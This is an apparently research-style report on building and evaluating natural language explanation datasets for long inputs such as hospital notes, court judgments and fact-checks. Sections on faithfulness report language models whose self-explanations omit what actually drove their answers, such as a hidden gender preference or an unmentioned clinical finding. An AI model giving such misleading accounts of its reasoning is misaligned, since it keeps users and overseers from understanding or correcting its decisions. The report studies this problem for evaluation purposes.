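# Datasets and evaluation for natural language explanations of model predictions on long documents

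## What natural language explanations are and what makes one good

A natural language explanation is free text that states why an input received its label or answer. The input may be a pair of sentences, a court judgment or a patient's hospital record, and the writer may be a person or a language model. When the same model makes the prediction and writes the explanation, the text is called a self-explanation. People want explanations because a doctor or fact-checker who sees only a label has no stated reasons to examine.

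A widely used short example comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added written explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs from an existing collection. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), conflicts with it or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. In one pair, labeled contradiction, the premise describes an adult in black who holds a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The annotator's explanation, which a reader can check against the pair in a few seconds, is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

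An explanation of a diagnosis in a hospital note takes longer to check. For *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), physicians explained the diagnoses in notes averaging 1,074.6 tokens. In an invented example based on its diagnostic criteria, a patient's history records breathlessness and the physical exam records swollen ankles. The test results include an enlarged left atrium on the heart ultrasound, an NT-proBNP (a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain) of 900 pg/mL, and an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out at each beat) of 32%. The diagnosis is heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. The symptoms raise a suspicion of heart failure, an NT-proBNP above 125 pg/mL strengthens it, the ultrasound confirms it, and an ejection fraction below 40% determines the type. To check this explanation, a reader has to find five facts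 in separate parts of the note and know thresholds that the note doesn't include.

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, often whole words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so the average note is about 800 words long. A context window is the number of tokens that a model can take into account at one time, including both input and output. Anthropic also counts the "extended thinking" that its Claude models produce before they answer. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, enough for more than 900 such notes. A document that fits in the window may still contain passages that don't affect the model's answer.

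### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, distinguish three forms of explanation.

A highlight is a part of the input that a person or method marks as the reason for a label. In the sentence pair, it might be "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". In the note, it might be the lines with the symptoms and test results. Many papers call this a rationale, but Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" because "rationale" implies a human-like intent. A highlight should be short and enough by itself to justify the label. Some labels can't be justified this way. In a dataset for detecting personal attacks, a comment without any attack contains nothing to mark, since the reason for its label is an absence. Neutral sentence pairs have the same problem, as do diagnoses that a doctor reaches by ruling out the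 alternatives.

Free text has no such limit, because the writer can add what the input leaves out. For example, the writer can state that holding a stick takes a hand, which is in neither sentence of the pair, or that 32% is below a threshold, which is not in the note. The drawback is that writers skip steps and contradict one another, and quality is hard to control.

Structured explanations are written in natural language but follow a fixed form, such as a chain of facts or a tree. In the data of Wang and colleagues, each reason is a triple of an observation copied from the note, a sentence on why it matters, and the diagnosis it supports. For the invented patient, one triple would contain the ejection fraction of 32%, the statement that a value below 40% indicates reduced function, and the final diagnosis. Together, the triples form a tree that leads from the evidence to that diagnosis.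 An evaluator can check each link separately, but the explanation cannot include a consideration that does not fit the form.

A dataset can also combine these forms. The e-SNLI annotators had to highlight the essential words first, and then write an explanation that used at least half of them.

### Plausibility, document support and faithfulness

An explanation can be good in several senses, and a high score in one of them is weak evidence for the others.

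Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). It depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor would spot faulty reasoning. For specialist documents, competent readers should therefore judge plausibility, and they may accept several different explanations of the same decision.

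Document support is whether the document backs up the explanation's statements about it. If the explanation of the heart-failure note mentions an earlier heart attack and the note records none, that statement is unsupported. A reader notices such an error immediately when the input is only two sentences, but with a long document even a cardiologist may find the invented heart attack believable and never look for it. Support should therefore be checked separately.

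Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must define and test it separately from plausibility. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning.

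Faithfulness also differs from document support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model with access to several documents that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct, but the model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from what it learned in training and then cited a matching document. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which one occurred.

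Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wallat and colleagues note that other researchers use "answer faithfulness" for what this report calls document support. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. The "faithfulness" metric of Wang and colleagues measures agreement with the physicians' explanations. A reason to keep support out of the definition is that an explanation can be faithful to the model's reasoning but wrong about the document. For example, a model may misread "no ankle swelling" as ankle swelling, base its diagnosis on that, and report exactly that.

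Suppose a model correctly diagnoses the invented patient. Its explanation cites the breathlessness, the swollen ankles, the NT-proBNP, the ultrasound and the ejection fraction of 32%. A cardiologist finds it convincing, and every statement in it matches the note. The note also contains "daily weights", a routine line from the ward's template that appeared in the model's training data almost only in the notes of heart-failure patients. When an evaluator changes the ejection fraction to 60%, which should rule out heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the model repeats its diagnosis. When the evaluator restores the figure and deletes the template line, the model switches to pneumonia. The explanation was plausible and the document supported it, but it omitted the line the answer depended on and presented the ejection fraction as decisive when the model had not needed it. The model could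 misdiagnose a patient with a healthy heart whose note contains the template line, and readers could not have anticipated that error from its explanations.

An explanation can also be faithful without making the model's reasoning seem sound. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". An explanation that named those words would be faithful and supported by the documents. It would not convince anyone that the classifier had understood the texts, which is why a developer would want to read it.

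Real models have produced cases close to the invented one. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' traits and skills, and often their ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model still chose the woman 70% of the time. In a medical exam question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

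Those models are old, and single cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Later results are mixed. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and found that only 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed from the question. That figure probably understates faithfulness because the test removed one concept at a time. If two findings are each enough for a diagnosis, removing either one changes nothing, although the model may have used both. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help other models predict how the explaining model will behave. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. Self-explanations therefore contain information about the models that write them, but they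 also omit things that matter. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

### Explaining before or after the answer

The order in which a model answers and explains limits what its explanation can be. Write x for the input, ŷ for the predicted answer and z for the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two basic orders as follows, where p(a | b) is the probability of producing a given b:

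- predict, then explain: the model draws ŷ from p(ŷ | x), then z from p(z | x, ŷ);
- explain, then predict: the model draws z from p(z | x), then ŷ from p(ŷ | x, z).

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. At best it accurately reports how the model reached the answer, and at worst it justifies a choice already made. An explanation written first can influence the answer, because the model can use that text when it answers. But it may not, because the model also still has the input x and may follow the template line in the note regardless of what it has just written about ejection fractions.

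Camburu and colleagues tried a stricter design, in which a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell from 83.96% for their answer-first model to 81.71%, while the share of correct explanations in a small hand-graded sample rose from about 35% to 64%. Putting the explanation first does not alone account for that gain, because the better system also had an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh individual words of the input. Without it, the share was about 50%. The researchers had also selected the answer-first model purely for its label accuracy. Although the label in the stricter design depends on the explanation, the design does not show how the first network arrived at that explanation.

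The two orders are harder to distinguish in current systems. Reasoning models generate internal tokens before they answer, and OpenAI notes that these tokens do not appear in the answer text. The explanation a user reads may therefore come after a long stretch of reasoning that the user never sees. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself affects the accuracy of its predictions. Evaluators should record the order and check whether the model gives the same answers without being asked for reasons.

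### What human explanations are for

A reference explanation is written by a person for a dataset, and researchers compare a model's explanation with it. It justifies the correct label. The e-SNLI annotators saw the label before writing their explanations, and the physicians in *DiReCT* worked back from a known discharge diagnosis to the observations that support it. A reference explanation therefore contains no information about how any model reached its prediction. It may not even record how a person would have decided, since people also make up justifications after the fact.

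A close match with the reference thus shows that a model's explanation resembles a good human one, which is evidence of plausibility. A poor match does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should differ from the reference to account for the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human labels. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

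Wiegreffe and Marasović name three uses for datasets of human explanations. Developers can use the explanations as extra training data to improve a model on the prediction task, or as supervision to teach a model to write explanations of its own predictions. Evaluators can use them as references to measure how plausible a model's explanations are.

A dataset built for one of these uses may suit another badly. Camburu and colleagues required explanations that make sense without the two sentences, and for neutral and contradictory pairs they accepted an explanation that gave only one of the reasons. Both rules are reasonable for collecting half a million short texts, but an evaluator who uses these texts as references will mark down a model for giving a second valid reason or for relying on a sentence that the reader can see. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore ask dataset builders to publish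 their exact instructions to annotators and to state which of the requirements an explanation must meet to be valid.

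## Why research used short inputs and what changes with long documents

In their 2021 review, Wiegreffe and Marasović found that free-text explanations were generally no longer than a few sentences. They named one exception, LIAR-PLUS, which uses the concluding paragraphs of fact-checks as explanations. The inputs were mostly short too, such as sentence pairs, multiple-choice questions, science exam questions and algebra problems. Some datasets in the review did contain long documents, including court cases and full articles on clinical trials, but these came with highlights instead of free-text explanations.

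### Why the first datasets were short

Researchers often added explanations to datasets that already had labels, so the inputs stayed the same length. Camburu and colleagues chose the sentence pairs for e-SNLI because the collection was already influential. CoS-E and ECQA both add explanations to an existing set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets that include human highlights into one benchmark. Their average document length ranged from 16 tokens in e-SNLI and 28 in CoS-E to 4,761 in a dataset of clinical trial articles.

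Payment also favored short texts. For e-SNLI, 6,325 people wrote explanations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers a set sum per small task, so they earn more by writing less. Camburu and colleagues noticed this effect, finding that annotators often gave one argument where the instructions required several. The problem was worst for entailment pairs, where the explanation had to justify every new part of the hypothesis. The error rate for these pairs was 19.55%, compared with 7.26% for neutral pairs, though some of the entailment errors came from annotators who merely repeated an obvious hypothesis.

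Long documents cost far more to annotate than short inputs. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence for a label, which took about 5 minutes for a film review and 31 minutes for a clinical trial article. The clinical trial articles needed medical professionals and cost about $13 per article. At that price, a dataset with as many items as e-SNLI would cost over $7 million and would contain only highlights, with no written explanations. For a set of Wikipedia passages, the researchers offered $1.50 per document and found afterwards that the work took 21 minutes on average. This came to about $4.30 an hour, which they wrote was less than they had intended to pay.

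The models of the time could not read long documents. BERT, a language model from 2018, accepted at most 512 tokens, and DeYoung and colleagues could not run their BERT-based token-scoring model on the two datasets with the longest inputs. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) listed three weaknesses of the models that then produced explanations. They handled long inputs poorly, invented explanations, and needed a lot of labeled data. Earlier systems typically cut a passage off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. If the reason for a label came later in the document, neither the prediction nor the explanation could use it.

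FiD-Ex avoids truncating the document by dividing it into chunks. The network's encoder processes each chunk separately, along with the question, and its decoder uses all the encoded chunks to produce the answer. With ten chunks of 512 tokens, the system could read about 5,000 tokens, and the computation needed for encoding grew in proportion to the number of chunks rather than the square of the length. Its explanations identified sentences in the document by number, so it could not make up a quotation. Lakhotia and colleagues did not test it on e-SNLI and CoS-E, two datasets of written explanations, because the inputs were single sentences. Research on long inputs and research on written explanations thus overlapped little.

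### Which causes remain

There is no longer a technical reason to test explanations on sentence pairs alone, because models now accept much longer inputs. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) traces the growth in input length from a few hundred tokens to as many as a million. Even a small open model, with only 4 billion parameters, now accepts about 256,000 tokens.

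Explanations have become cheaper to produce for some purposes. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured how much they improved a model's answers. Where both kinds existed, explanations by another language model were competitive with human ones, so a developer who only wants better predictions may not need human writers. But the explaining model had received the correct label, and the experiment measured the accuracy of the answers, not whether the explanations were right. Someone who needs reference explanations for a set of court judgments still has to pay a lawyer to read the judgments, or at least to check what a model wrote about them, and this costs more as the judgments get longer.

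Recent research on faithfulness still relies heavily on the old short datasets. For tasks in which a model both answers and explains, Sun used e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. In ComVE, the model picks which of two short statements goes against common sense. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations, then tested on ComVE and another set of short questions. Dhaini and colleagues used six benchmarks, but only e-SNLI and ECQA included human explanations. The human raters in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) also judged explanations of e-SNLI pairs. These four papers are a small sample, and the medical exam questions of Bolla and colleagues are a partial exception. Still, anyone who reads in a 2026 paper that a method makes explanations more faithful should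 check how long the inputs were.

Short inputs make it easier to test explanations by editing the text. Cheah and colleagues insert a word into the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. With "secretly" added, a model might change its account of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. The researchers needed about 2,000 such examples for each split of their data, and they had to build a new set for each model because a word that changes one model's answer may not change another's. This is practical with inputs of a few dozen words, where a single word also has a fair chance of changing the answer. In a 5,000-token article, most single words could change without affecting the answer, so the same test would take more work and reveal less.

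### What length changes

Goldman and colleagues argue that the number of tokens is a poor measure of how hard a long input is. They propose two other measures, dispersion (how hard it is to find the necessary information) and scope (how much of it there is). For example, a question about New York City's population can be answered with one easily found figure from the city's Wikipedia article, so both are low. To find out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy, a reader has to combine at least two passages, which raises dispersion. To explain what makes the city prominent in the world, a reader needs much of the article, which raises scope. They found few tasks that were high on both measures, and most tasks had a small scope.

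For explanations, these differences cause several separate problems.

The evidence for an answer may be scattered across a long document. In *CRAwLeR* (2026), a dataset for searching legal texts that refer to one another, no single passage with necessary information is enough by itself. An explanation that cites only one of them may be accurate and still fail to justify the answer. Scattered evidence is also a problem for systems that search a document first and give the model only the best-matching pieces, commonly five or ten. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that in texts of a million tokens, a system had to fetch 890 pieces to cover every test question that depended on two linked facts. The hardest question determines that number, so most would need fewer. But a model that receives only ten pieces may well lack one of the two facts when it explains its answer.

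A long document may repeat the same evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a review that contains the word "great" twice, but an annotator highlights only one occurrence. The highlight is valid, but the model may have used the other one. Repetition makes evidence easier to find, so Goldman and colleagues count it as lowering the difficulty. But it also makes faithfulness harder to test, as with the medical findings that were each enough for a diagnosis. The same ejection fraction can appear in a patient's ultrasound report, progress notes and discharge summary, so deleting one copy may not change the model's prediction.

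Evidence within a long document may conflict. A hospital record can list a drug on admission and note on the third day that the doctors stopped it. An explanation that cites either entry will pass a simple check that the document supports it, but a good explanation has to identify which entry counts and why. This problem rarely arises with sentence pairs, because the task there is to label whether the two sentences conflict.

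A prediction may also depend on something the document doesn't contain, and a highlight can't mark missing text. A reader can confirm in seconds that a sentence doesn't mention a dog, but to confirm that a contract has no clause against working for a competitor, they have to read the whole contract, including the definitions and annexes. An explanation can at best list the places where such a clause would normally appear.

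Sometimes a label depends on evidence spread throughout the text. For example, dozens of weak signs may together indicate whether a novel's narrator is reliable or whether a long review is favorable on balance. A highlight sufficient to support the label would cover a large part of the document. A written explanation can summarize the pattern, but a reader must know the text to verify the summary.

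Whoever writes the explanation therefore has to choose which evidence to include. In the data of DeYoung and colleagues, ordinary highlights covered 1.38% of the text in clinical trial articles, while annotators who had to mark everything relevant covered 4.47%. The figures for film reviews were 7.45% and 19.10%. The comparison is rough because only a subset of the documents was marked exhaustively, but it suggests that ordinary highlights contain less than half of the evidence. Two competent annotators could therefore correctly choose different passages.

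Finally, readers can't check the explanation at a glance, as the example of the invented heart attack showed. If the explanation includes citations, they can quickly look up the cited passages and catch invented evidence, but they have to read the rest of the document to find evidence the explanation left out.

### How models handle evidence in long texts

One older line of work tried to get highlights from the model itself, without human marking. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) used Longformer, a 2020 model that handles longer texts by letting most tokens attend to only some of the others. The paper took the tokens with the highest attention scores as the highlight and compared them with human highlights of film reviews using F1, which combines the share of chosen tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the method found. Longformer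 classified the reviews well, with an F1 of about 94 out of 100. Its highlights scored 5.90 on positive reviews and 5.71 on negative ones, compared with 5.46 and 6.02 for random choice.

Length was only part of the problem. Scores rose to 25.46 and 27.27 when Bujel and colleagues ran RoBERTa, a model for shorter texts, on one sentence at a time and trained a new layer to combine the results. The reviews were not very long either, averaging 774 tokens in the version that DeYoung and colleagues used. The experiment measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Bujel and colleagues also doubted that scoring highlights token by token would scale to longer documents, and noted that few long datasets had the necessary labels. This doubt has held up better than the result for Longformer, which few people would use for this purpose today. In a 50,000-token document with much repetition, exact overlap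 with the words one annotator chose means little.

In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used training datasets of questions and answers about long documents. They drew 1,000 samples from each, cut the documents into chunks of at most 1,200 characters, and used a language model to search every chunk for sentences that supported the answer. Only 12.1% of the chunks contained such sentences.

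Chen and colleagues also asked whether answers draw on more evidence when the document is longer. They measured this with the evidence-length elasticity, written β. Let M be the number of chunks in a document and E the number of chunks that supply evidence for the answer. The elasticity is the slope of the line that best fits the logarithms of the two across many samples:

log E = α + β log M

Here α is a constant. If a document becomes k times as long, the expected number of chunks with evidence is multiplied by k^β, so it grows in proportion to length when β = 1 and stays the same when β = 0. For the seven datasets together, β was 0.150, and for single datasets it ranged from −0.006 to 0.341.

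If an answer about a 20-chunk document uses 4 chunks, it uses 20% of the text. With β = 0.150, making the document ten times longer multiplies the number of chunks used by 10^0.150, or about 1.41. An answer about a 200-chunk document would therefore use between 5 and 6 chunks, less than 3% of the text, compared with 40 chunks if use grew in proportion to length.

A low elasticity is a warning sign when the labels are supposed to depend on the whole document, but it can be fine otherwise. In these datasets, 82.4% of the questions asked for a single piece of information, and a question about one clause of a contract needs only that clause, however long the contract is. Selecting examples with more evidence and longer chains of reasoning from the same pool of candidate questions and answers improved models' average score on six long-context benchmarks by a modest 1.16 points. These results don't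 measure explanations of predictions directly, but anyone choosing an explanation dataset could run the same check by counting the passages each explanation uses and plotting the counts against document length. A flat line would mean either that the labels never needed more than a few passages or that the annotators stopped looking once they had enough.

Longer explanations also have more parts that can be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that answers with longer chains of reasoning tended to have a smaller share of steps that followed from their evidence. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.253 on a scale from −1 to 1.

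Even when the evidence is present, a model may fail to use it. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims to verify, along with the evidence for or against each. They put the evidence as one block inside unrelated text from a Wikipedia article on llamas, varying the total length (about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens) and placing the block at eleven positions from start to end. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was usually highest when the evidence was near the beginning or the end.

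Some models lost a lot of accuracy. On claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time when it saw only the claim and 82% when it also saw the evidence without filler. When the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 52%, lower than with no evidence at all. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B reached 83% with the evidence in the same position and at the same length. Its lowest accuracy with evidence in the middle was 76%, at 4,000 tokens. Longer inputs therefore don't always reduce accuracy, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

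The models in this experiment are small and old, and today's best models may lose less. On the other hand, the task was easier than most real ones. Text about llamas is easy to tell apart from evidence about a political claim, whereas the filler in a hospital record is about the same patient as the evidence. The evidence also came in one block, so the models didn't have to collect it from several places.

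*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) found a somewhat different pattern in real documents, using six datasets with average document lengths from about 1,300 to 8,500 words. Answer quality generally fell as the evidence came later in the document, and it did not recover for evidence near the end. The paper tested models from 2024 or earlier. Position is also tied to content in real documents, since the later parts of a scientific paper may be harder. It is safest for evaluators to record where the evidence lies in each document and report results by position for the model they are testing.

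The fact-checking experiment is also relevant to Wallat and colleagues' point that a correct citation need not have influenced the answer. On claims about climate change, Llama-3.1-70B was right 83% of the time from the claim alone and 84% with the evidence. An evaluator can look for such cases with one extra run of the model without the document. If accuracy barely changes, citations to the document are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

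## Using explanations that professionals have already written

Judges and professional fact-checkers have to give public reasons for their decisions. In a judgment, a court sets out the facts, the parties' arguments and the grounds for its ruling. In a fact-check, a journalist presents evidence about a claim and then rates it. Using these texts saves a dataset builder most of the cost of annotation, since a qualified person has already read the material and written the explanation. The builder still has to split each text into an input, a label and an explanation. A careless split causes label leakage, where the input reveals the answer the model is supposed to work out.

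Explanations written by professionals can provide more than a list of evidence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) says that a justification must also explain how the evidence led to the verdict and which assumptions the writer relied on. Only some of the datasets below meet that standard.

### Court judgments

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik et al., 2021) introduced the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which contains 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to April 2020, averaging 3,231 tokens each. A model receives the judgment without the final decision and predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Only 56 of the cases have explanations, which are sentences that legal experts marked as reasons for the decision. That is enough for a rough test but not for training. A measured accuracy of 50% on 56 cases could easily be off by 13 percentage points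 in either direction.

Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, built a much larger dataset, PredEx. It has 15,222 cases from the Supreme Court and the high courts, averaging 4,504 tokens, and the longest has 117,733. Ten third- and fourth-year law students each annotated about 30 judgments a week between April 2022 and October 2023. They copied out the passages that were pivotal to the judge's reasoning and were told not to add reasoning of their own. One student handled each document, and senior experts settled the doubtful cases. The explanations are long highlights, since they consist of passages from the judgment itself, although they read like free text.

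In both Indian datasets, the input can contain the reasoning that the model is supposed to supply. In an invented example, judges hear an appeal against a conviction for theft. They write that the trial judge told the jury to treat the defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. They add that this was a serious error and that a properly instructed jury might have acquitted. In the last sentence, they allow the appeal. If the dataset builder deletes only that sentence, a reader can guess the outcome from the one before. A model can then answer "appeal allowed" by understanding the judgment, without predicting anything. If it also copies the sentence about the serious error as its explanation, it will match the reference perfectly.

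The usual way of shortening judgments, keeping only the end, makes this worse. Nigam and colleagues trained language models on only the last 1,000 words of each PredEx case because Malik and colleagues had obtained their best results from the last 512 tokens. Judges usually draw their conclusions at the end of a judgment, so that part also reveals the most about the outcome.

Nigam and colleagues also describe the training input as including the decision and, for the explanation task, the reasoning. This may just be a loose description of the training pairs. Their tuned model was right only 52% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected appeals, which would be strange if its input had included the decisions, but anyone who reuses the training setup should check what the model receives. The low accuracy also matters for the expert ratings of explanations generated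 on PredEx, since those explanations accompanied predictions barely better than chance.

One fix is to give the model less of the judgment. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) used a classifier to sort the sentences of ILDC judgments by role, then gave the models the facts, statutes and precedents. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) also cites the argument that predicting from facts is closer to real use, where no judgment exists yet. Its corpus of 702,945 Indian cases has outcomes but no explanations, so it used PredEx to train its model to explain predictions.

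This only partly fixes the problem, because a judge writes the summary of the facts after deciding the case and may leave out whatever didn't matter to the decision. The judge also chooses which precedents to cite. Still, a model that reads only the facts and precedents has to connect them to an outcome by itself. Both Indian datasets remain in use. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains appeal rulings, uses the 3,044 test cases of PredEx and the 56 expert cases of ILDC. Readers of such results should check which parts of the judgment the model received.

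The Swiss annotations handle this better because the annotators read more of each ruling than the model is given. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) uses 108 cases in German, French and Italian, selected from a corpus of 85,000 rulings by the Federal Supreme Court. The model is given only the facts section. Two law students and a lawyer read the whole ruling, including the court's reasoning, and then marked which facts supported the outcome and which opposed it. They could mark part of a sentence, since a single sentence can contain facts on both sides. For example, a sentence might describe a driver who braked in time but was over the speed limit.

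The marks against the outcome are the most distinctive feature of this dataset. An explanation that lists only the facts in favor of a ruling may look complete next to an Indian reference explanation, but an evaluator with the Swiss annotations can check whether it addresses the facts against the ruling. These marks are the least certain, because the annotators agreed on them less often and had to resolve the conflicts in discussion. The facts sections average only about 350 words, and the dataset has highlights but no written explanations.

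Removing the court's reasoning also doesn't remove every clue. Santosh and colleagues replaced the lower court's name in the facts section with another court's name. The name averages only seven words, but the change reversed some of the models' predictions.

*HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most promising source of long written explanations. It contains 4,000 criminal judgments from Hong Kong, averaging 1,632 tokens. Ten graduate students in legal linguistics assigned each sentence one or more of 26 roles, such as a charge, a party's argument or reasoning from case law. More than one person labeled a tenth of the data, and agreement on that portion was 0.8 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

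With these labels, dataset builders can measure how much of a judgment still reveals the result after they delete the ruling. Statements of the result make up 3.64% of the labels, and the court's reasoning makes up 27.96%. In an average judgment of 73 sentences, deleting the result removes about three sentences and leaves about 20 sentences of reasoning.

HKJudge has no ready-made explanations, but a builder could use the fact sentences as the input (about 960 tokens per judgment) and the reasoning sentences as the explanation (about 540 tokens). This would pair the facts of a case with the court's full written reasoning, which the Indian and Swiss datasets do not do. Three details need care:

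- In appeals, the annotators labeled the lower court's reasoning and ruling as facts. The appeal court did have this information before it decided, so it can stay in the input, but the builder should keep it on purpose and not by accident.
- A party's argument and the judge's reasoning can use almost the same words, and the right label then depends on who is speaking.
- Some sentences that state the result also contain a reason. In one ruling that Xuan and colleagues quote, the judges dismiss an appeal partly because of a concession by the appellant.

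Another Hong Kong dataset, LegalHK, already divides judgments into three broad parts. However, Xuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 extracted the information with only partial expert review, and that the dataset excludes cases from the two highest courts.

Even if the split is perfect, the published reasons may not be the real ones. Suppose three judges dismiss an appeal. Two of them don't believe the main witness, but a finding that the appeal came too late is easier to defend, so all three sign a judgment that mentions only the delay. A model might predict the dismissal because the witness's story kept changing. It would have identified what persuaded most of the judges, but an evaluator who compared its explanation with the published reasons would mark it wrong. Xuan and colleagues note that judgments serve to justify and legitimate a decision as well as to make it. An evaluator can't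 tell from the judgments alone how often the stated and actual reasons differ.

### Fact-checking articles

LIAR-PLUS is based on PolitiFact, an American website that rates public statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018), in *Where is your Evidence*, extracted a justification for each of 12,836 statements by copying the section of PolitiFact's article headed "our ruling" or "summing up", or the last five sentences if there was no such section. They then deleted any sentence that contained the verdict or related words. This extraction was good enough for their goal of improving claim classification.

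In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) instead used the same justifications as examples of the explanations a system should produce. After removing very short articles, they had 12,679 items. The system receives an article without its closing summary (about 904 words on average) and has to produce something close to the justification (about 89 words).

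An explanation of this kind may only summarize the input. One claim in the dataset is that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. In the article, the fact-checker reports that two American spills in 1970 rank among the ten largest well blowouts in the world, and that three scientists said a spill's impact has little to do with its volume. The justification makes the same two points more briefly and concludes that it makes no scientific sense to call the 1969 spill the last major one. The fact-checker had already found the evidence and worked out why it mattered.

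A system trained on such pairs learns to shorten a finished argument, which helps readers who won't read a whole article, but it doesn't learn to build one from interview notes and industry statistics, as a fact-checker with a new claim would need to do. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) describes a better dataset for that purpose, AVeriTeC, which contains over 4,500 claims. Its evidence is a set of questions and answers based on the open web, and a written justification connects this evidence to the label.

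Extracting a justification by deleting the verdict sentences can also damage the text and still leave the answer in it. In LIAR-PLUS, the justification for a claim about Donald Trump's political donations begins mid-sentence, with "but public records show", because either the deletion rule or the software that split the text into sentences cut off the beginning. The same justification ends by stating that the claim "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", which is nearly PolitiFact's definition of "mostly false", the claim's label. Alhindi and colleagues later added forbidden words that their list had missed, but a list of single words can't catch every paraphrase.

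Atanasova and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the rating and measured macro F1, the average F1 over the six ratings. A classifier that read the articles scored 0.313, and one that read the cleaned justifications scored 0.443. This advantage probably comes from what the fact-checkers added when they wrote the justifications rather than from the shorter length, because a classifier that read only the four sentences from each article that best matched the justification scored 0.300. The fact-checkers' addition could be clearer reasoning or hints about the rating that remained after cleaning, and these scores can't distinguish between the two.

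Some LIAR-PLUS justifications are only the last sentences of an article. For example, one claim is that Canada created more jobs than the United States in January. Its justification includes figures for November and December, and an argument that January fits the general pattern once population is taken into account. It leaves out the January figures, which are presumably earlier in the article. This justification seems to come from the rule that takes an article's last five sentences, but that is hard to confirm because the dataset doesn't record which rule produced each item.

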